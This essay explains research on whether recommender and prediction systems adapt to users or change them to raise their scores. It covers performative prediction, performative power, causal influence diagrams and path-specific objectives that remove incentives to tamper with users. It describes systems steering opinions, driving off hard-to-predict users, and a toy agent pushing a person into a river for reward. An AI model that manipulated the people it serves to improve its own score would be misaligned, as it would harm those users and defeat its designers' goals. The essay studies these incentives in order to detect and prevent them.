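# Whether AI systems that change their environment and users can be told apart from systems that adapt to them

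## What is the difference between adapting to an environment and changing it?

A machine-learning system can affect the environment it is used in, so one that scores well may have adapted to that environment or changed it into one that it fits. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) illustrates the difference with a program that predicts what a website's users will click and is scored on its accuracy. Accuracy can rise because the program gets better at predicting, because users become more predictable, or because users who are hard to predict leave.

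A system adapts when it improves its score by fitting the environment as it would be without the system's influence. It steers when it improves its score by changing the environment, which includes users and anything else outside the system that its inputs or scores depend on. If a program on a news site steers, Krueger and colleagues would regard that as a form of cheating, since the program has changed the task instead of solving it. But the program broke no rule, because its designers specified accuracy as the goal without restricting how to achieve it. It is hard to write a metric that rewards accuracy only when it comes from better prediction.

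### Recommender systems and how they learn

A click predictor is the core of a recommender system, software that chooses or ranks what each user sees. According to Arvind Narayanan's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2023), most of these systems essentially estimate how a user will respond to a post from how similar users responded to similar posts. The response they estimate is engagement, which means clicks, likes, viewing time and anything else a platform can record from moment to moment. YouTube, for example, ranks videos by how long it expects the user to watch. Platforms also have longer-term aims, such as advertising revenue and user satisfaction, but they have no good way to trace how a single ranking decision affects those aims, whereas they can record a click immediately. The predictions for any one user are poor. On most platforms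 people engage with fewer than 1% of the posts recommended to them, and on TikTok with a little over 5%, which Narayanan attributes to people being hard to predict. A system's score therefore has a lot of room to rise, whether the system adapts to users or changes them.

A click predictor typically learns by supervised learning. Engineers supply past cases, each with an input (a user, an article, the time of day) and a label (clicked or not), and an algorithm adjusts the program until its outputs match the labels. The program must then generalise, which means doing well on cases outside its training data. The usual theory assumes that new cases come from the same data distribution as the old ones, so that each kind of case turns up as often as before, and that no case affects the next. Under these assumptions steering cannot happen, because no prediction affects any later case.

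Reinforcement learning makes the opposite assumption, that each action the system takes can change the situation it faces next. The algorithm strengthens whatever behavior leads to more reward over time. A robot that learns to walk to its charging point changes its own future inputs, as its engineers intended. A click predictor in daily use falls between the two approaches, because its mathematical model may represent users as fixed even though its output determines what they read.

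### Who turns up, and what they click

Distribution shift is a change in the data distribution over time, whatever its cause. It can change either factor of the joint probability P(x, y) = P(x) P(y | x), where P(x) is how often an input x occurs and P(y | x) is how likely the label y is given that input.

A change in P(x) is covariate shift, which for a recommender can mean that different users are visiting. Krueger and colleagues give the example of a media outlet whose inflammatory stories attract readers with extreme views and put off moderate ones. A change in P(y | x) is concept shift, which can mean that the same user now clicks on different things. Their example is fake news. Psychologists have found that people who have seen a false story once tend to rate it as more accurate afterwards, which is known as the illusory truth effect. Krueger and colleagues presume, reasonably, that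 interest in such stories grows along with belief in them.

Whether a change in a reader counts as concept shift or as a change in x depends on what x includes. If the program records only that the reader is forty and lives in Leeds, a new taste for conspiracy stories is concept shift. If it also records last month's clicks, some of that change will appear as a change in x.

Covariate shift and concept shift both happen all the time in industry. *Inherit4Rec* (2026), a paper on scaling up commercial recommenders, attributes covariate shift to changes in the user population, the items on offer and the platform's exposure policy (which users see which items), and concept shift to users' evolving interests. The exposure policy differs from the other causes because the recommender itself determines it.

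A crash predictor trained on summer data faces a distribution shift when it is used on snowy roads, but it did not cause that shift. Krueger and colleagues coined the term "auto-induced distributional shift" for a shift caused by a system's own outputs. Fybish and Susnjak (2025), in *When Predictions Shape Reality*, make the same distinction for hospitals. An ageing population changes the mix of patients regardless of what a model does, while a model that sorts patients by urgency can itself change who arrives and when.

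An auto-induced shift can happen without changing anyone. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that a system's policy can alter the situations it meets even while the environment's underlying rules stay fixed. For example, a feed that shows someone only cycling videos will collect a log full of cycling, though that person's tastes may not have changed.

The term "auto-induced shift" also doesn't imply that the shift benefits the system, though later writers have blurred this. The survey *AI Alignment* (2023) describes auto-induced shift as a system altering the data distribution "in pursuit of reward", and *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (2021) describes it as an agent's capacity to learn to move users' opinions to its own advantage. The original definition requires only that the algorithm cause the shift. The narrower descriptions assume that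 the shift also serves the system, which still has to be argued for.

### Influence, incentive and selection

The statement that a feed changes its users in order to raise its score combines three claims, which can be called influence, incentive and selection. Influence means that the system causes a change. Incentive means that the change raises the system's score. Selection means that training favoured the behaviour because the change raises the score.

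Suppose a news site has equal numbers of partisan and moderate readers, and its recommender leans towards angry stories. If some of the moderates get fed up and stop visiting, the recommender has influenced who reads the site. But if moderates' clicks are just as predictable as partisans', losing those readers doesn't change the recommender's accuracy, so there is no incentive to drive them off.

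Suppose instead that moderates are harder to predict. Their departure now raises average accuracy, which creates an incentive to drive them away, but that incentive may not have shaped the recommender's behavior. If the algorithm learned from a fixed log of old clicks, its training did not depend on who came back the next day, and it shows angry stories because people click on them.

Selection occurs if the engineers run twenty variants of the recommender side by side for a month, each on its own group of readers, then build the next generation from the most accurate one. A variant that happens to lose more moderates has an edge and may win because of it, even though nobody wrote down a preference for losing readers and no variant contains anything like a plan to lose them. Calling this an incentive means only that losing moderates helps the score, not that the system wants to lose them.

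Krueger and colleagues draw a slightly different distinction. They call an incentive present if the behaviour would raise performance, revealed if the learner would pick up the behaviour more often than chance given enough capacity and training, and pursued if the learner actually does it. A revealed incentive can go unpursued. For example, it may be too hard to learn which articles drive people away, or changing the interests of those who stay may improve performance more. Good behaviour from one trained system is therefore weak evidence about the training method, so they deliberately built test environments simple enough that any learner open to the incentive could act on it.

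Removing a system's incentive to influence people does not remove its influence, either. The site with the fixed log still loses its moderates. Having no incentive to change people's preferences also differs from having an incentive to preserve them. Krueger and colleagues think the first is often preferable, since software shouldn't try to stop good arguments from changing people's minds.

Most disputes over real systems are about which of the three claims the evidence supports. If a feed's readers grew more extreme and there is good reason to think the feed caused it, that establishes influence but doesn't settle the other two claims.

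### When the change is the purpose

A collision warning predicts that a car is about to hit the one in front. If the warning works, the driver brakes and the crash does not happen. People buy the system to change its environment in this way, which also changes its future data. *Advanced driver assistance*, Mueller's overview for the US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, gives a 27% reduction in rear-end crashes from warnings alone. For large trucks, the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Study Estimated 22 Percent Reduction in Large Truck Crashes* (2025) gives a figure of 44%, from a comparison of trucks with and without the equipment.

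Krueger and colleagues distinguish a collision warning from a manipulative news feed by whether the change each causes agrees with its goal. The warning is meant to reduce collisions, and the change it causes does reduce them. The feed is meant to better predict the interests of its existing users, and manipulating those interests does not serve that goal.

A system's score can conflict with its goal. If the collision warning is scored on how often the crashes it predicts happen, every crash it prevents counts as an error, so the incentive works against the warning's purpose. Scoring it on crashes per mile removes this conflict, even though the warning influences drivers in the same way under both scores.

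The test is easy to apply to cars, because everyone agrees that crashes are bad. News feeds are harder. Meta's *Facebook Feed AI system* gives the aim as showing people content they enjoy and find interesting, and the method as predicting what they are most likely to engage with. A feed that narrowed its readers' interests to a couple of topics and then served those topics might meet that aim as written. It would be working as designed if the aim refers to the interests readers have now, but perhaps not if it refers to the interests they arrived with, and the wording fits both. Some influence on taste may be deliberate. Recommenders show users unfamiliar material to learn whether they like it and, as Narayanan adds in the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, perhaps to give them new interests. Knowing how the system works will not settle which of these changes are acceptable, because that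 depends on people's values.

### Why the score does not settle it

Suppose the news site has 100 partisan readers and 100 moderates, and the recommender correctly predicts 90% of the partisans' choices and 60% of the moderates'. Each reader visits once a day, so overall accuracy is 75%. Any of three changes would raise it to 80%.

| What happens | Partisans | Moderates | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
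| Starting point | 100 readers, 90% | 100 readers, 60% | 75% |
| The model gets better at predicting moderates | 100 readers, 90% | 100 readers, 70% | 80% |
| Half the moderates leave | 100 readers, 90% | 50 readers, 60% | 80% |
| The moderates' interests narrow | 100 readers, 90% | 100 readers, 70% | 80% |

Breaking accuracy down by group would reveal the departures, because accuracy on the moderates has not changed. It would not distinguish the other two cases, a better model and a narrower set of readers, because both give the same figures for each group, and no record of correct and incorrect predictions can tell them apart.

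A medical prediction model can score better because its use harms patients. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical hospital that limits palliative radiotherapy for end-stage cancer to the patients expected to live longest. Its model, trained on old records, correctly predicts that patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so the hospital stops treating them. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy than slow-growing ones, so these patients now die even sooner. The survival gap between the two groups widens, and the model ranks survivors above non-survivors at least as well as before. This case involves influence, and also incentive because the harm helps keep the score high, but it doesn't involve selection because the model had finished training before it affected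 anyone.

A falling score is no easier to interpret than a rising one. van Amsterdam and colleagues work through eight combinations, which vary by whether the predicted outcome is good or bad, whether doctors previously treated everyone or no one, and whether the model's ranking of patients improved or worsened after deployment. Better ranking goes with harm in two of its four cases and with benefit in the other two, and the same is true of worse ranking. This simple setting has only a single yes-or-no fact about each patient, but a richer one would hardly make the score easier to interpret.

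Intensive-care doctors know the benign version, in which a model appears less accurate because clinicians act on its predictions and prevent the outcome. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* gives the example of a model that predicts a patient with sepsis will have dangerously low blood pressure within six hours. Clinicians give fluids and hydrocortisone, the patient's blood pressure stays at a safe level, and the model appears to have overestimated the risk. In *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026) simulated the effect with a model whose real predictive ability never changed. When the probability of treatment rose by 0.16, the measured share of true cases that the model caught was off by about 40%, and the measured share of its alarms that were correct was off by about 65%.

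A system that performs much better in live use than on stored data, where its outputs reach nobody, may be steering its users, but the gap can also have other causes. Recommenders learn from logs that the deployed system, users' past behaviour and the platform's filters have already shaped. *Causal Representation Learning for Generalisable Recommendation* (Felekis, O'Riordan and Corcoll, 2026) explains that these logs differ substantially from the items the system has to rank in use. Results on stored data are therefore a poor guide to live results even if no user has changed.

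Telling adaptation from change requires knowing what would have happened without the system's influence, which logs don't record. Ansari and colleagues try to reconstruct this for medical alarms. They estimate how much treatment lowers the risk, calculate how many alarms would have proved correct without the extra treatment, and evaluate the model against that number. In their simulations, the corrected figures are close to the true ones. But the method needs a sound estimate of the treatment's effect, and it assumes that no unmeasured factor influences both treatment and outcome, which cannot be confirmed from the data.

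## How much of a system's success comes from steering?

In performative prediction, deploying a model changes the data it predicts. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) formalized the idea. In one of its examples, a bank charges a higher interest rate to a borrower it expects to default, and the higher rate makes default more likely. The framework lets researchers ask how much of a model's accuracy comes from fitting people as they were and how much comes from changing them.

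Supervised learning looks for the model with the lowest average loss (a penalty for wrong predictions) on a fixed data distribution. Perdomo and colleagues replace the fixed distribution with a distribution map, D(θ), which gives the data that would result from deploying model θ. A model's performative risk, PR(θ), is its average loss on D(θ). The map simplifies by assuming that the same model always produces the same data and that nothing else in the world is changing. Most of the map is also unknown, because a firm can observe D(θ) only for models it has deployed.

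A model is performatively optimal if no other model has a lower performative risk. It is performatively stable if it does at least as well as any other model on the data its own use produces, so that retraining on those data returns the same model. A firm can check for stability by fitting the best model to current data and comparing it with the one in use. It can't check for optimality this way, because current data don't show how users would behave under a different model. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in a survey also titled *Performative Prediction*, compare stable models to echo chambers, because the data a stable model produces never show another model doing better.

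### Splitting the loss in two

Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, use the framework to separate learning from steering. Let φ be a model already in use, and let R(φ, θ) be the average loss of a new model θ on the data that φ produced. Then

PR(θ) = R(φ, θ) + [R(θ, θ) − R(φ, θ)].

The first term is the new model's loss on existing data. The term in brackets is the change in its loss that results from deployment changing the data. The equation is true by definition, since it adds and subtracts the same quantity, but it separates two ways for a firm to lower its loss. A firm that only learns, or adapts, minimises the first term, which it can do with stored data. A firm that also steers minimises the sum, so it must find out how users react, either by modelling their reactions or by running A/B tests, which give random groups of users different versions of the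 system. The same split applies to other scores, such as viewing time.

A negative steering term establishes influence and incentive, but not selection.

### A coin that follows the forecast

Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the framework with a biased coin whose bias depends partly on the prediction. The coin flip can represent whether a reader of the news site clicks on an angry story. Half the readers are partisans (x = +1) and half are moderates (x = −1). A reader clicks with probability 1/2 + (m + et)x, and the model predicts 1/2 + tx. Here m determines how much the two groups differ without the model, t determines how much the model predicts they will differ, and e is the strength of the feedback from predictions to clicks. This feedback might arise because the site displays the story more prominently to readers it expects to click.

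Let m = 0.1 and e = 0.25. Untouched partisans then click 60% of the time and untouched moderates 40%. If a group clicks with probability p and the model predicts f, the expected squared error is p(1 − p) + (p − f)². The first term is the randomness in readers' choices, which no prediction can remove, and the second is the model's own error. The first term shrinks as p moves away from 1/2, so steering lowers the loss here by making readers' choices less random.

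| Model | t | Loss on untouched users | Change due to steering | Loss once deployed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicts 50% for everyone | 0 | 0.250 | 0 | 0.250 |
| Fitted to untouched users | 0.1 | 0.240 | −0.005 | 0.235 |
| Reached by repeated retraining | 0.133 | 0.241 | −0.009 | 0.232 |
| Performatively optimal | 0.2 | 0.250 | −0.020 | 0.230 |

The performative risk is 1/4 − 2mt + (1 − 2e)t². It is lowest at t = m/(1 − 2e), which equals 0.2 here. Perdomo and colleagues give the same formula. The model with this t has the lowest loss of any model once deployed, but on readers it has not influenced, it does no better than predicting 50% for everyone. Its whole advantage over that guess therefore comes from steering.

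The optimal model also visibly overestimates how often partisans click, predicting 70% when the actual rate is 65%. If an engineer refits the model to these data, t becomes 0.15 and the loss on the stored data falls from 0.230 to 0.2275. But after deployment, the refitted model's weaker predictions influence readers less, and the loss rises to 0.231. An offline test would therefore favour the refitted model, even though it does worse in use.

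Optimising performative risk can reduce a model's influence. If e is −0.25, so that predictions make the two groups more alike, the optimal t is 0.067, below the 0.1 that fits readers the model hasn't influenced. In this case, influence makes readers harder to predict, so the best model limits it by making more cautious predictions. Traffic forecasts can work this way, because drivers crowd onto a road that an app predicts will be clear.

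### Retraining with no aim to influence

Firms commonly respond to a distribution shift by retraining. In the idealised version, which Perdomo and colleagues call repeated risk minimisation, a firm repeatedly fits the best model to the data its last model produced and deploys it. In the coin example, each retraining replaces t with m + e × t. Starting from the model fitted to untouched readers, t goes from 0.1 to 0.125, then 0.131, and settles at m/(1 − e), or 0.133.

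Each round of training treats the data as given, and nothing in the procedure rewards the model for influencing users. Even so, partisans end up clicking 63.3% of the time instead of 60%, and moderates 36.7% instead of 40%. The model predicts exactly these rates, so an engineer who checked it against current data would find it perfectly calibrated, even though it helped produce the behaviour it predicts. The model's influence also lowers its loss, but training did not select the model for that reason.

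The size of the steering term depends on which data are used as the baseline. Hardt and colleagues allow φ to be any earlier model, so the existing data may already reflect steering. When the baseline is the stable model's data, the stable model's steering term is zero, and the optimal model's gain from steering is 0.007, down from 0.020 when the baseline is untouched readers. A firm that uses its present users as the baseline will count the effects of its earlier models as learning.

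### Where retraining leads

In the coin example, each round of retraining cuts the distance to the stable point to a quarter. Perdomo and colleagues prove more generally that retraining converges to a single stable point if εβ/γ is below 1. Here ε is how far the data can move for a given change in the model, β is how strongly a change in the data alters the slope of the loss, and γ is how sharply the loss curves around its minimum. If users react too strongly, retraining may never converge. In one of their examples, the outcome is 1 whenever the prediction is below 1/2 and 0 otherwise, so the retrained model alternates between predicting 0 and predicting 1 forever.

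Abrupt responses like this occur in practice. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) cites schools in Wisconsin, where students whose predicted chance of graduating fell below a cutoff were much more likely to graduate than those just above it. Schools often use such a cutoff to decide who gets extra help.

Strong influence also makes stable models hard to find. According to *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026), finding a stable model can be as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in a general game once εβ/γ is even slightly above 1. An efficient method for that problem is unlikely to exist. Finding a stable model can be this hard even with a quadratic loss and users who respond linearly.

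Farina and Perdomo avoid the difficulty by letting the firm choose at random among several models. A no-regret algorithm is one whose average loss over time approaches that of the best single model in hindsight. If a firm uses one, a random draw from all the models it has deployed is close to stable on average, however users respond. Ordinary gradient descent is a no-regret algorithm when the loss is convex. In the alternating example, retraining on all past data instead of only the latest batch brings the predictions close to 1/2. Since common algorithms reach this stability in almost any population, a system's good fit to its own data is weak evidence that it has not steered its users.

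A stable model can also have a high loss. Perdomo and colleagues show that stable and optimal models are close together when influence is weak and the loss is strongly curved, but *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) points out that they can be far apart in general. *Failure Modes in AI Retraining Dynamics*, a theoretical study by Banihashem, Collina and colleagues, examines AI systems retrained on their interactions with users. It finds that even when the system and its users have the same goal, retraining can settle on a poor outcome because it explores too little, and in some cases the outcome is worse than the starting point. Retraining more often does not always help. In a model of people adapting to automated decisions such as credit approvals, *Collective dynamics of strategic classification* (2025) finds that faster retraining can lead to a state where unqualified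 applicants mostly game the system.

*Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) gives a more optimistic result for systems with very strong influence. Hardt assumes that the average outcome is the sum of a stable signal that doesn't depend on the model, such as a video's quality, and a feedback part proportional to the prediction. If the firm penalises large predictions or rescales them after each round, retraining converges to the direction of the stable signal, which means that the model ranks items correctly but may exaggerate the differences between them. This holds even if clicks depend 90% on the platform's ranking and only 10% on quality. The same happens with the coin, where retraining correctly identifies partisans as the keener group but overstates the gap.

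The correct ranking depends on feedback being equally strong for every item. Hardt also shows that the ranking can be wrong when the strength varies. For example, two videos might have stable signals of 0.2 and 0.3. If feedback has a strength of 0.5 for the first and zero for the second, plain retraining settles on predictions of 0.4 and 0.3, which ranks the worse video first.

The stable signal may also be missing if people's preferences change. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (2026) analyses generative models that retrain on their own outputs while users' preferences change as the models do. With no outside data, the process collapses onto a single output. Mixing in a fixed source of reference data prevents this and leads to an equilibrium that depends on those data and their share of the mix, regardless of where the model and its users started. Whoever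 picks the reference data therefore strongly influences users' eventual preferences.

### Performative power

How much a firm can gain from steering depends on how far it can move people. Hardt and colleagues define performative power as the largest average change in people's data that a firm can cause through its choice of algorithm:

P = max over f of the average over users u of E[dist(z(u), z_f(u))].

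Here z(u) is a user's current data, z_f(u) is what the data would be if the firm adopted algorithm f, and dist is a chosen measure of distance. An investigator has to specify the users, the data and the range of algorithms. Someone studying a video platform's power over its viewers, for example, could use the hours each viewer spends on radical content as the data. The investigator doesn't need to know the firm's aims or its market. The definition counts helpful and harmful changes alike, and it measures what a firm could do, whether or not the firm does it.

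A firm's performative power limits how much it can gain by steering, and a firm with none gains nothing. If a firm trains a model on existing data in the ordinary way, the model's performative risk exceeds the optimum by at most 4LP, where P is the firm's performative power and L is the most that the loss can change per unit of change in the data. This is because if no algorithm can move the data far, the data from any two models are similar, and a model that does well on one set does nearly as well on the other.

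The upper bound can be far above the actual gain from steering. If the news site starts with untouched readers and can choose any t from 0 to 0.2, it can shift each group's click rate by at most 5 percentage points. Assuming no reader changes behaviour unless that shift requires it, P is 0.05. One changed click alters the loss by at most 0.4, so the bound is 4 × 0.4 × 0.05, or 0.08. The actual gain is 0.005, the difference between the fitted model's loss of 0.235 and the optimal model's 0.230. A firm can therefore have high performative power and still gain little from changing people.

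### Monopoly, personalisation and competition

Hardt and colleagues study how market conditions affect performative power in a model called strategic classification, in which people alter their data to get a favourable decision. For example, video makers might change the length or description of their videos to win recommendations. Each person knows the firm's rule and makes the easiest change that works, provided the decision is worth the effort.

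In this model, a monopolist's power depends on how much better its service is than the alternatives. If a favourable decision is worth γ and the best outside option is worth β, participants will bear a cost of at most γ − β to change themselves. Performative power is then at most 2L(γ − β), where L now converts a participant's costs into distance, so a monopolist whose service is no better than the outside option has no performative power.

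Personalisation maximises a monopolist's power over participants, because a firm that can set a separate rule for each person can demand from each the largest change that person is willing to make. A single cutoff mostly affects people near it, since those well above it need not change and those far below it won't find the change worthwhile. The proof assumes that the firm can identify everyone and use any rule it likes, so this is a limiting case.

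Competition between just two firms can remove each firm's power to change participants' behaviour on its own. This result assumes that the firms offer identical services, judge participants on a single feature, accept anyone above a threshold, and can't use a rule that loses money. It also assumes that participants go wherever they get the better deal. At a symmetric equilibrium, both firms use the lowest threshold that breaks even. Neither firm can lower its threshold without making a loss, and if one raises its threshold, participants go to the other. Similarly, two shops selling the same product can't raise prices above cost. Social networks don't fit these assumptions well, because people who leave one usually can't take their contacts with them.

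A market can change its users even when no single firm has much power. Hardt and colleagues also consider many firms that share users evenly and all take their own influence into account. As the number of firms grows, the equilibrium approaches the stable point that a monopolist would reach by retraining. In the coin example, a monopolist chooses t = 0.2, two firms each choose 0.16 and ten each choose about 0.138. With more firms, t approaches 0.133, but it never falls to the 0.1 that would fit readers whom no firm had influenced. If the firms collude, they return to 0.2. Competition therefore removes the extra influence of deliberate steering but leaves the influence that comes from all the firms predicting the same people.

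### The missing untouched users

Separating adapting from steering requires a baseline of how users would behave without the system, which the 2020 framework leaves out. *Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems* (2024) points out that the framework considers only deployed models, so it can't define the effect of deploying a model compared with deploying none. The coin example avoids this problem because a model that predicts 50% for everyone happens to influence nobody. A news feed has no such neutral setting, since any order puts one story first.

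Firms' logs rarely include users the system hasn't affected. In the coin example, the stable model's logs show partisans clicking 63.3% of the time. That rate fits the true values, m = 0.1 and e = 0.25, but it fits m = 0.133 and e = 0 equally well, which would mean that the site had influenced nobody. More logs of the same kind won't help, because a reader's group determines the prediction. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner explain that logs can separate the two effects if the firm randomised its predictions and recorded them, and in some cases if the predictions took only a few distinct values. Logs from a smooth, deterministic predictor may not separate them. Outsiders often don't have the logs, and measuring performative power on a real platform requires separate methods.

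Hardt's work on stable signals offers a way to recover the baseline from a firm's own history. If the response is linear and nothing else is changing, three successive models are enough. In the coin example, the first three values of t are 0.1, 0.125 and 0.13125. The second step is a quarter of the first, so e is 0.25, and m is 0.125 − 0.25 × 0.1, or 0.1. The firm can therefore learn how untouched readers would behave without observing any. This works only while the models are still changing. Once retraining reaches the stable point, there are no steps to compare, and the firm would have to deploy a different model to recover the baseline.

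Hardt notes that the method is also sensitive to outside changes. If partisans' untouched click rate rises from 60% to 61% before the third model, and moderates' falls from 40% to 39%, the third value of t becomes 0.14125, and the same calculation gives e = 0.65 and m = 0.06. These one-point changes have nothing to do with the site, but they more than double its apparent influence.

*Partially Performative Prediction* (Lee and Zrnic, 2026) treats such mixtures of causes as normal, and models the data as partly a response to the deployed model and partly outside drift. The outside part can make retraining more stable because it dilutes the feedback, but it also shifts the point that retraining moves toward. Lee and Zrnic prove that retraining keeps up with this shift if the feedback is weak enough and the drift is slow. A firm can therefore keep its predictions accurate for years without learning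 how much of the change in its users it caused.

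## Can a system's design show whether it has a reason to change its users?

Logs rarely show how users would have behaved without the system, but its designers know what information the system receives, what it chooses and how they score it. If no change in users could affect the score, the system has no incentive to steer them, regardless of what the logs show. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) develops a way to check this with diagrams of cause and effect.

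### Causal influence diagrams

A causal influence diagram is a set of variables joined by arrows. A square stands for a decision the system makes, a diamond for its score, and a circle for any other variable. An arrow into a decision means the system knows that variable's value when it decides. Any other arrow means that one variable directly affects another. The arrows can't form a loop, so a diagram of feedback over time needs a separate variable for each moment.

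Everitt and colleagues use the example of a recommender that picks posts for a user and scores a point for each click. The user arrives with some opinions, and the system picks posts using a model of them. The posts may change the user's opinions, and both the posts and the changed opinions affect what the user clicks. Posts therefore affect clicks by two routes:

- posts → clicks
- posts → influenced opinions → clicks

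A system that adapts to its users gains clicks by choosing posts that suit their existing opinions, while a system that steers them also gains clicks by changing those opinions.

The diagram should describe the world, not only the data the software records. *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* gives the example of two students, Alice and Bob, who have clicked on the same three articles about student politics. Alice is interested in politics, while Bob clicked because his friends were in the cover photos. The recommender has identical records for both, but Alice is more likely to click on an article about federal politics. A diagram that contained only the recommender's records would leave out Alice's interest in politics and any effect the articles had on it.

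### Instrumental control incentives

A system has an instrumental control incentive on a variable when influencing that variable is a means to a higher score. The formal definition separates the effect of a decision through that variable from its other effects. Suppose the best policy shows a reader an angry story, which the reader clicks 60% of the time. Now keep the angry story on the page, but give the reader the opinions they would have had after seeing a calm one. If the click rate falls to 50%, the system has an instrumental control incentive on the reader's opinions. In symbols, there is an incentive on a variable X if, for every optimal policy,

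E[U(X_d) | what the system knows] ≠ E[U | what the system knows].

Here U is the score, and U(X_d) is the score if X took the value it would have had under another decision d, with everything else about the decision unchanged.

The definition requires only that the two sides differ, so it also covers changes that lower the score. If clickbait reduces readers' trust in a site but adds more clicks than the loss of trust takes away, the site's recommender has an instrumental control incentive on trust, even though it would score higher if trust stayed intact.

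Everitt and colleagues prove that a causal diagram of a system allows an incentive to change a variable exactly when a directed path runs from the system's decision, through that variable, to its score. If there is no such path, the system has no incentive to change the variable, whatever the click rates. If there is one, some click rates would create the incentive, but the actual ones may not. For example, if angry stories make some readers click more and others click less by the same amount, and the system can't tell these readers apart, the two effects cancel out and there is no incentive.

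An earlier paper, *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020), explains both halves of the path with the example of a lecturer. The lecturer wants students to do well in a test and must decide whether to put a lecture online. The decision affects attendance, which affects the results, so attendance is on the path. Illness also affects the results, but the lecturer cannot influence it. Similarly, a recommender has no control incentive on the opinions users arrive with.

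The criterion does not cover side effects. If opinions had no effect on the score, the diagram would show no incentive to change them, but the posts might change them anyway. A path in the diagram also does not show that the system will exploit it. Carey and colleagues note that incentive analysis assumes a system is "smart enough" to do what helps it reach its goals. *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* (2024) studies a common type of algorithm, the contextual bandit, which learns from feedback what to show each user and treats tastes as fixed. In the paper's model, users' tastes change in response to what they see, so the algorithm influences them, but its calculations leave that influence out. A diagram would still show the path from posts through tastes to clicks.

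A diagram also doesn't measure how strong an incentive is. A path that adds one click in a million looks the same as one that adds half of all clicks. The arrow from posts to opinions represents a claim about people, which nobody can check by reading the software. The design does show whether opinions can affect the score, and if the score is clicks, they almost always can. *User Tampering* finds the path in the leading designs for recommenders based on reinforcement learning, and argues that no practical redesign of their input data would easily remove it.

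The criterion is therefore most useful when there is no path. *MONA* (2025), which presents a method for training short-sighted agents, uses it to prove that these agents have no control incentive on states beyond the immediate result of an action. An ordinary reinforcement-learning agent has such an incentive on every later state.

### Rewarding predicted clicks

Everitt and colleagues propose removing the path by changing how the recommender is scored. Engineers train a separate model of the user's preferences and reward the recommender for the clicks this model predicts, instead of the clicks the user makes. Changing the user's opinions then doesn't affect the score, so the recommender no longer has a control incentive on them. It still has an incentive to raise predicted clicks, so it still picks posts that suit the user.

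This works only if the model predicts clicks from the user's original opinions, before earlier posts changed them. Everitt and colleagues suggest training the model to predict how many clicks each post would get if the system offered that post alone.

*User Tampering* points out a practical drawback of this repair. If someone develops an interest in politics independently of the feed, a model of their original tastes will keep predicting that they don't want political articles. Updating the model from their recent clicks would fix this, but the model would then also reflect the recommender's influence again.

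*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) raises a more basic objection. Companies commonly build such a model by fitting it to past clicks, which come from people whom recommendations have already influenced. Suppose readers click on 50% of calm stories, while their click rate on angry stories rises from 40% when they first arrive to 60% after a week of reading them. A model trained on single stories offered to new readers predicts 40% for angry stories, so the recommender shows calm ones. A model fitted to the site's ordinary logs may predict close to 60%, so the recommender shows angry ones. If angry stories had no effect on readers, both models would predict 40%. The policy of the recommender trained with the second model therefore depends on how stories influence people, which the repair was meant to prevent.

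The same diagram describes both versions. To show the difference, Kenton and colleagues give each variable a second node, called its mechanism, which specifies how the variable responds to its causes. When the model comes from old logs, an arrow runs from the mechanism of users' opinions to the mechanism of the score, and another runs from the score's mechanism to the recommender's policy. They conclude that the original diagrams are reliable only if no variable other than a decision has a mechanism that depends on another mechanism.

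They interpret this dependence as goal-directed influence on users, which seems too strong for the example above. Changing its present readers doesn't raise the recommender's score, because the predicted clicks stay the same whatever happens to those readers. It shows angry stories because its model treats an acquired taste as an original one. Their objection is stronger if the model also takes a reader's recent history as an input. The model can then learn that readers click more after several angry stories, and the recommender can raise its predicted score by showing several. That would be steering, even though the score no longer counts real clicks.

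### Leaving one path out of the score

Kenton and colleagues accept that Everitt and colleagues probably had a different procedure in mind, set out in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022). Farquhar and colleagues call part of the environment, such as political beliefs, "delicate" if it is hard to write a reward for and easy to harm by deliberate action. Engineers train the system on a score that leaves out any gain it makes by changing beliefs, so they don't have to decide which beliefs it should encourage.

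Let a be a recommendation, ā a default recommendation, and Z the user's preferences. Ordinary training uses the score U(a, Z_a), where Z_a is the user's preferences as they develop in response to a. A path-specific objective uses U(a, Z_ā), where a has all its other effects but preferences develop as they would have under ā. Since Z_ā doesn't depend on a, this objective includes no path from the decision to preferences.

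Engineers can estimate Z_ā in three ways. They can simulate how preferences would develop under a trusted policy, use a rule for how preferences tend to change, or hold preferences fixed. The predicted-clicks repair is the version with fixed preferences. (Which baseline is right for a particular person is partly an ethical question.)

Farquhar and colleagues demonstrate a path-specific objective with an agent trying to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way earns a reward of 1. The short way earns 10, but a person is blocking it, and the agent can push that person into a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person in. An agent whose path-specific objective treats the person's position as delicate takes the long way. But if the person ends up in the river by accident, the second agent takes the short way. It adapts to changes in the person's position without deliberately causing them.

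A path-specific objective is hard to calculate for real users. If recommendations have effects over more than one step, no experiment can measure the score directly, even with unlimited data. For example, new posts may change how often someone visits a site, which affects both their clicks and their tastes. The score combines the visits that the new posts cause with the tastes that would have followed from the old visits, and no real user has both. Engineers must therefore use a simulation or further assumptions. Farquhar and colleagues point out that even an inaccurate estimate removes the incentive, provided it doesn't depend on the system's decision. But if engineers fit the estimate to users whom the system has already influenced, the objection from *Discovering Agents* applies again.

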